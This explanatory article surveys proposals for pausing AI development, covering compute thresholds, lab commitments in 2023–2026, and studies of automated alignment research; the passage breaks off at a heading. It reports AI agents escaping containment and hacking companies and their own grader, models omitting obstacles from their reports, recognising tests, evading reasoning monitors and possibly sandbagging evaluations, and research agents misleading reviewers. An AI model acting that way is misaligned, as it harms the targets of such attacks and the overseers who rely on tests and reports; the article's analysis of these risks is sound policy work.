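# How to use a pause in AI development: compute thresholds, registration of labs, monitoring of training and funding for alignment research

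## What a pause is and which measures have been proposed for it

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated limit. Existing systems stay in use, and companies can keep selling them and training smaller ones. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop for six months. Later proposals include a list of laws, a call to prohibit superintelligence, a petition from AI companies' staff and, in the autumn of 2026, weaker plans for a pause from the heads of those companies. As of early December 2026, no government has ordered a pause.

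An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure for turning an input, such as a question, into an output. To set the parameters, a computer starts with more or less random values, tries them on a piece of text, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous computation of this sort. Its size can be measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP in this sense is the total number of operations, not the number per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used for training, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at full speed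 for 100 days would perform roughly 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though chips in real training runs run somewhat below full speed.

Most proposals for a pause focus on the amount of computing power, or "compute", used for a general-purpose model. The reasons go back to *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Compute largely tracks what a model can do. It is also easier to measure than talent, data or algorithms, and few firms supply it.

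A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but is nowhere near the frontier now, so the meaning of a limit tied to a named model changes every year. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In a summer 2026 incident that illustrates the problem, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, the attacks had nothing to do with the task, and the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

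### Pause, pacing and ban

Pacing means slowing the improvement of the most capable AI systems without halting it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says explicitly that it does not mean stopping training. Under the definition in his essay, companies take enough time over each model to align and safeguard it, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause, by contrast, sets a limit that nobody may exceed while it lasts.

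A permanent ban has such a line but no end. Hardly any of the well-known proposals ask for one outright, but the border between a ban and a long pause is blurry. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. On paper that is a pause with two exit conditions, but someone who thinks the conditions will never be met will read it as a ban, and someone who expects them to be met in ten years will read it as a ten-year halt. While the 2023 letter set its limit on training runs, which one can at least try to measure beforehand, the statement prohibits an outcome, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An authority applying it would have to judge in advance which runs might produce such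 AI.

### Holding a pause and using it

If a government orders a halt, it has to keep everyone below the limit and make sure that something useful happens in the meantime. These two jobs call for different measures.

Maintaining a pause requires a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. It also requires registration, so that an authority knows who is developing large models and what they are training, and monitoring of data centres to detect undeclared training runs. Using the pause means doing alignment research and creating what governments lack: agencies with competent staff, auditing rules and liability law.

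Halting development and making use of the time are separate tasks, and either can fail while the other succeeds. A government could fully enforce a halt and find at the end that nobody had learned anything. Researchers and regulators could also work hard without a halt and fall further behind each month. The Future of Life Institute raised this worry in 2023, arguing that governance is slow by design and that a pause would "hold the moving target still". Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach alignment researchers much.

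### The letter and the two lists of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signatories wanted other AI research to continue, but with a focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

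The letter gives little detail on how to maintain the pause, with no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and no method of verification. Critics at the time objected instead that stopping would hamper innovation and give an advantage to whoever did not stop.

*Policymaking in the Pause* followed on 12 April with seven recommendations to governments, meant to apply whether or not the labs heeded the letter. The pause itself is not one of them. Six concern what governments should build during the pause, and the institute conceded that six months might not be enough to finish. Only the recommendation on compute would do much to maintain a halt. *AI Policy Proposals* (2023), published that November by the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, puts a halt first among its 15 items. It argues that a catastrophe could begin while a model is still in training, and that no known method can rule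 this out for models more capable than existing ones. Rules about release would then come too late, so the limit has to apply to training.

| Measure | Job | Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Existential Risk Observatory, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | Holding | Not among the seven; the March letter asks for it | Cap at the size of GPT-4's training run, falling as methods improve |
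| Permission to train | Holding | Access to large amounts of compute only after a full risk assessment | Licence for any frontier model that the cap still allows |
| Watch on hardware | Holding | Monitoring of data centres; identity checks on customers for chips and cloud computing; firmware that alerts regulators to large unauthorised runs | Tracking of chip locations; checks for unlicensed training |
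| Capabilities research | Holding | None | Prohibition, publication included, where expert committees expect gains at the frontier |
| Reversibility | Holding | None | Guarantee that any increase in frontier capabilities is reversible |
| Training data | Holding | None | No training of language models on copyrighted material, partly to slow progress |
| Outside testing | Both | Independent audit and certification before deployment | Evaluations during and after training, and audits, as conditions of the licence |
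| Safety research | Using | More public money; at least 25% of the resources of any national AI lab | Public money, but none for hardware |
| Institutions | Using | A capable AI agency in each country | An international agency; a summit every six months; referendums on superintelligence |
| Liability | Using | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems | Full liability for the company that trained the model |
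| Public information | Using | Standards for tracing AI-generated content; disclosure by chatbots | Official recognition of extinction risk; publication of labs' alignment plans |
| Leaked models | Using | Compulsory watermarks inside models | None |

In the table, "capabilities research" means work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less compute. The Observatory wants to prohibit it because a breakthrough in methods could allow a training run permitted by the cap to produce a dangerous model. This ban would be far more intrusive than a cap because it would restrict what people may study and publish. The Future of Life Institute's brief includes no similar measure.

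The groups also disagree about money. The brief compared nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022 with an estimate of only about 100 people working full-time on making AI safe and aligned, and called for governments to make up some of the difference, including by providing computing resources. The Observatory would fund research but buy no chips. It points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all began with at least a partial focus on safety and that many people now think they mostly sped AI up, and it does not want governments to repeat this. It accepts the drawback that technical alignment work would then stay with the companies. The Observatory also says that nobody yet knows how to keep a pause in place for more than a few years, and it lists this among the questions for public research.

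### From outside campaign to company policy

The *Statement on Superintelligence* was published on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the first signatories. More than 70,000 people have since signed.

In 2026 calls for a pause began to come from inside the industry, because AI companies were handing a growing part of AI development to AI. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic (June 2026), reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May. If this goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wanted a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier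 work to be in place before anyone needed it. They expected that Anthropic would use it if its closest rivals did the same and could prove it.

A credible pause, they argue, needs several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms. Someone has to specify beforehand what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Each lab also has to be able to check on the others, although a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. One lab could stop alone tomorrow, but the main effect would be that another lab took the lead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, Anthropic itself made a stronger promise in 2023, when it pledged to halt work that might be dangerous. It loosened the pledge early in 2026 so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

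On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324 signatures. Business Standard stressed that the letter neither calls for a pause nor proposes slowing today's models. The letter leaves open whether the tools should be used. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Support among staff varied by company. One count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), put it at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

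By September some of the same people wanted at least a slight slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the call, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

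Two more statements followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation and again argued for slowing down, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would be revised over time, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each successive threshold.

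Both companies had by then voluntarily stopped some training. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety work. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a short wait before any new model helps to build its successor. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* described both of Anthropic's steps as a pause. Each company delayed only its own work, for a period it chose and could end at any time.

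### Long halt, slower progress, or neither

Those who want a long halt include the Existential Risk Observatory, the signatories of the superintelligence statement, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a few legislators. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in a November 2026 post, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. Soares thought the employees' letter was far too soft. Its opening line says a good outcome "is not guaranteed", which Soares considered too weak a description when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Those percentages are Soares's summary of expert opinion, not a survey result. Soares said that a bridge would close at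 once if engineers disagreed like that about it. Thezvi shared some of the complaint but defended the vagueness, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatures.

The company leaders want pacing. Their employees' positions are harder to determine, because the letter was written so that people who disagree with each other could sign it. One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban, while another wrote that they were not in favour of stopping at all. Not everyone accepts that the companies' version of pacing slows development much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi argued that Anthropic draws others into the race by racing to the front to set a good example.

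Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced, wants to open up AI self-improvement to as many people as possible. For those who do want to slow it, he proposed forbidding the lab with the best model from using it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But it would advance again once someone else trained a better model, so the proposal would do more to spread power, which is Howard's main concern, than to slow progress.

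President Trump rejects a slowdown for a different reason, competition with China. Two days after the September call, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on the subject, and China as pursuing its own rules.

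American authorities have instead taken steps that stop well short of a halt. California's governor signed an order to explore a "kill switch" for AI, according to Digital Journal's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord with the White House, which The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes as voluntary. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, but no limit on training.

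The closest thing to a government-imposed stop came earlier in 2026. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it (Fortune, 2026). These restrictions covered who could use finished models, not the training of new ones.

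## Whether extra time would improve alignment

The argument that a pause would make AI better aligned depends on four claims:

1. Alignment is unsolved.
2. Alignment research gets further with more time and effort.
3. It can get further without anyone training stronger models.
4. The time gained is worth more than the ground that rivals make up meanwhile.

A pause would waste time if developers could already make models aligned and check that they were. It would also be counterproductive if alignment research needed ever stronger models, because the pause would stop that research. People who are equally worried about AI can therefore disagree completely about pausing. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate on pausing in which David Manheim argued for stopping larger and more dangerous models. He came away convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions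 rather than values.

### How far alignment is from being solved

Few people at the leading AI companies now claim to have solved alignment. Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, wrote in June that developers definitely need better techniques before they can be confident about recursive self-improvement. Incidents that companies disclosed between July and September 2026, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, give his view some support. They include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company, and Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

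Not all of these incidents are evidence of misaligned aims. Meta's and Google's models were taking tests of their hacking ability, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave Muse access to the internet. If a model is told to hack and hacks the wrong machine because somebody left a connection open, that is a failure of containment at least as much as of alignment. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence of misaligned aims, because the attacks were not part of the agents' task.

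Newer models don't look clearly better aligned either. According to OpenAI's November 2026 safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models become more capable. That is plausible, but misleading evaluations would also make it difficult to check.

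In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covers three ways its models might cause a catastrophe, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. For one of these, misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

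The possibility that models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do serious damage is a better argument for a pause than any of the incidents. If so, each more capable model reduces that protection, and a halt to training would preserve it. But the review also suggests that methods that could miss a rise in risk could miss a fall too, so a government might have no good way to tell whether its pause had worked.

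### Whether the models are worth studying

Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal because he saw little use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares research into their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do behave in worrying ways that researchers can observe. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

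Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents more capable than OpenAI's, but no worse aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is roughly right, the extra year or two has to begin almost immediately.

Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one proposal for using the extra time, a response to the AI employees' letter that asks for much better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), a great deal of effort on automating alignment research, and well-funded outside auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies. Even if a government hires auditors quickly, they need calendar time to gain experience, because they learn by doing audits and cannot do several years' worth in a month.

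In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause on grounds close to Amodei's. She argued that alignment research depends on feedback, with researchers trying something on a model, seeing how it behaves, and correcting it. A cap at GPT-4, in her view, would have confined them to models they could already align pretty well. She also said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and they spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little and left the field with misleading ideas.

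Her critics disputed her history and, more importantly, the conclusion she drew from it. Daniel Filan replied that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one of her examples of early work that had aged badly, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. A long argument followed, from which Astral Codex Ten concludes that Bostrom made some useful theoretical points but that most of his practical guesses now look outdated. Another reply was that the failure of one approach is no evidence that its successor will work.

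Belrose was optimistic about the successor because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and because companies had already trained language models to be helpful and to refuse bad requests. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes objected that such training might only teach a model to say nice things to people who have power over it while keeping different goals. Neither side could settle this by experiment in 2023, and it remains unresolved. But a model that recognises tests more often and is better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning is closer to what Harth and Byrnes feared than to what Belrose expected.

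So her optimism about alignment has held up less well than her point about feedback. If a 2023 pause had confined researchers to GPT-4, they could not have studied anything like the incidents of 2026, although those incidents would not have happened either. A problem with the feedback argument is that people can repeat it every year. In 2029, someone could say that the models of 2026 were too weak to teach anyone much. People who make this argument therefore need to say what a model must be able to do before it is worth pausing to study. Amodei's answer, in effect, is that it must be able to deceive, cheat and attack, and current models can.

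Belrose also expected a pause to push research into secret labs and countries with looser rules, to make safety research wait for government approval, and to end in a sudden jump in capability. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, and dangerous if it succeeded. In the discussion under her essay, she put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%, and the chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at around 30–40%. With those numbers, no amount of alignment research could justify the pause, because it could remove at most two percentage points of risk. Manheim answered that treaties usually do some good even when they fall short, and that none had yet led to global tyranny. He also said he wanted a stopgap until international regulation was in place, not a halt after which everyone would carry on as before.

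### Whether it would take decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led theoretical work on alignment before 2020, thinks a year or two is far too little and argues for an international halt that might last for decades. Its researchers have drafted an agreement that would hold back superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. They accept that this would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, leaking some sensitive information through inspections, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. They say that even governments that doubt the argument about alignment have reasons to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt on demand.

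MIRI and Amodei disagree about how much researchers can learn from experiments on today's models. Soares has compared building a safe general AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. On this view, researchers are learning to correct systems that people can still correct, but the system that matters most will be the first one that people can't correct. Results from models such as Claude or GPT-6 would then never be quite enough, and researchers would need theory for the rest. However, MIRI itself spent years on theory without solving the problem, and several decades of further work during a halt might also fail to solve it.

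Research can also be slow because its steps have to come in order. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a post from 2025, discusses whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, meaning work that people cannot speed up by doing its parts in parallel. If so, more researchers or AI agents would help much less than more years. In a discussion of the post, one participant thought the chance that alignment requires a pause that long could reasonably be put as low as 15%, but that even 15% made Anthropic's focus on racing look crazy. Another put the chance at about 5% and replied that a rise to 50% would not change their strategy much. They would rather work on reducing the overall risk from 40% to 20% than aim for a world where it is below 5%. So the two might still disagree about a long halt even if they agreed about how difficult alignment is.

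### What AI agents can already do

AI agents now do some alignment research, which gives a rough idea of how quickly parts of it can go. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This is a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Nine agents working a total of 800 hours reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. Wen and colleagues say that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to work on them.

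In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with disguised harmful requests, and claims that a source does not support. For each failure, they used a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and measured the problem with three to five public benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours.

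Each agent read a survey of earlier research, picked a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, and an evaluator that the agents could not tamper with scored the result. All five agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities did not count.

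The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Suppose a training method raises the share of honest answers a model gives from 40% to 91%. The method has closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

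Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents made progress on all ten alignment failures. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues make both points and do not treat it as a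 direct comparison. Still, in 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

This is mostly encouraging for a pause. The work needed no new frontier model, and the training runs were tiny. An H200 does 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so half an hour on one chip is at most about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days would do nearly 50 million times as much. A limit anywhere near the size of GPT-4's training run would not restrict this kind of research, which answers part of Belrose's worry.

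But the results are also a reason to doubt that this sort of research needs a long pause, because time did not limit the agents. If agents can reduce a measurable failure in two days, they could do 21 such projects one after another in six weeks, and many more if they ran them in parallel.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method closer to the frontier, having Claude Sonnet 5 work for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, scores 72%. During a pause, existing models would have to do alignment work on other existing models, and this result suggests they can do a useful amount of it.

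The study's limits show more clearly where extra time would help. All ten failures have benchmarks or automated audits, and nobody tested whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also worry that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. An agent running these experiments would have to wait for them to finish, however fast it thinks, so a year would allow more progress than a month.

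Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating attempts became the method reported for a failure. However, the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might be harder to catch.

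### Who checks the research

Automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI doesn't cheat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The risk it examines is that the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so developers could go ahead with a badly aligned model while believing they had succeeded. The paper sets aside sabotage by the AI, and also the case where nobody finds a solution, since people would then know they had failed.

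That makes the ability to tell good research from bad very important, and current models are not good at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

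Other researchers agreed with the preferred answer on an estimated 77% of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the best models at general agentic tasks. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which would mean it usually chose the wrong proposal when both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

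One commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. More effort might change both results. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, but when Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

So far, newer models have not been better judges of research, at least on the test that was rerun. A pause would achieve much more with good automated judges, but delaying it until a stronger model can fill that role may therefore gain nothing. Meanwhile people have to do the judging, and they are slow. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that there may be too few human researchers, working too slowly, to solve alignment without AI's help. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers'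 preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time before any discussion, barely better than chance. Discussion, together with the filter for strong confidence, raised this to 68%, and a pause could provide the time that such discussion takes.

### When to stop

If a pause can last only a limited time, it matters when it starts. Astral Codex Ten reports that nobody in the 2023 debate would defend a simple six-month halt starting immediately. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so such a halt might not have delayed it.

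Supporters of a "surgical" pause would stop just before someone builds dangerous AI, when researchers have the most capable models that are still safe to study, and would keep the pause shorter than their lead over less careful rivals. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years. A leading lab could in principle do this alone by using its lead to work on safety. But nobody may know how close dangerous AI is or how big the lead is. Supporters respond that estimates of both should be very conservative.

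Amodei, who rejects a pause, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. If so, a lab acting alone could stop for a few months at most before rivals caught up, and all American labs together could stop for a year at most. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but gaining that much time would require either an agreement that includes China or a slowdown in which the leading labs keep advancing.

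Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, proposed using tests rather than guesses to decide when to pause. Under this conditional pause, regulators would set a level of risk in advance and measure it with standard evaluations. A company whose model reached that level would have to stop improving the model's capabilities until it could show that the danger would not arise. For example, the pause could start when a model can do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

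Shah argued that delaying a pause until a test triggers it would give researchers stronger models to work with, and perhaps a longer pause, because people would be more willing to stop once the evidence was clear. It would also be easier to agree on, since no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The test could come too late, so Shah proposed setting the trigger very low. Manheim worried that governments will not be ready if they wait for the trigger before starting to negotiate treaties, which takes years.

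The developments of 2026 have made a conditional pause more attractive, because the evidence Shah was waiting for has started to appear. They have also made it less reliable, because it depends entirely on evaluations, and a model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose, in which case the pause is never triggered. Even so, Amodei proposed in November that governments block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This amounts to a conditional pause for a company that cannot make those improvements.

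After OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

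On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. According to WPXI, Amodei said the time was for strengthening security and improving alignment, and that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay.

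Six weeks is short compared with the year or two in Amodei's September essay. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

It is not clear how much of the time will go to alignment. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the reason it gave there was to protect the model's weights (its parameters) against theft. Amodei gave improving alignment as a second reason in his essay five weeks later. Security is worth having, because a pause would achieve little if somebody could steal the best model and continue developing it, but protecting the weights does not make a model pursue its developers' aims.

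Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objects mainly that nobody outside the company can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The blog does accept that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic's new rule for successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use it for work on alignment and security, and Anthropic itself decides which category the work falls into.

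The line between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw, even in good faith. Chen and colleagues built a system that uses agents to improve a model's scores on safety benchmarks. Much the same system would do capabilities research if it were given different benchmarks.

An earlier pause at Anthropic had a more definite purpose. After disclosing in July that its agents had taken unauthorised actions in three incidents, the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks where a model is rewarded for success. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Outsiders could not observe that pause either, but they knew what had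 gone wrong and which activities had stopped.

Embedded evaluators could deal with part of the problem by confirming when pretraining starts and which projects use a new model in its first two weeks. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, but Tech Trenches notes that his essay does not say anyone checks the 14 days. Confirming the dates would show only that Anthropic had waited. To find out whether the wait improved alignment, the evaluators would need to know what the company tried and how its models behaved before and after, in tests that the models did not recognise as tests.

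## Choosing the compute threshold

A pause that starts when a model fails a test is only as reliable as the test, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Most proposals for a pause therefore rely on a measure that the model cannot influence, the number of FLOP used to train it.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and amount of data. Test results arrive only once there is a model to test, which is too late if a catastrophe could begin during training, as the Existential Risk Observatory believes. Tests also find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for, which is why Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, don't use them as the main trigger. They want a worldwide "pause button" that controls access to chips, and they describe compute as a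 pragmatic, if indirect, proxy for risk.

Compute is also physical. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, repeats an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An authority can find the chips, keep people from using them and measure how much computation they do, but it can't do the same with an idea for a training algorithm.

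Compute has tracked capability fairly well. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in which performance improves with compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, uses this relationship to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores when the company does not disclose how it trained the model.

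### How much 10^25 FLOP is

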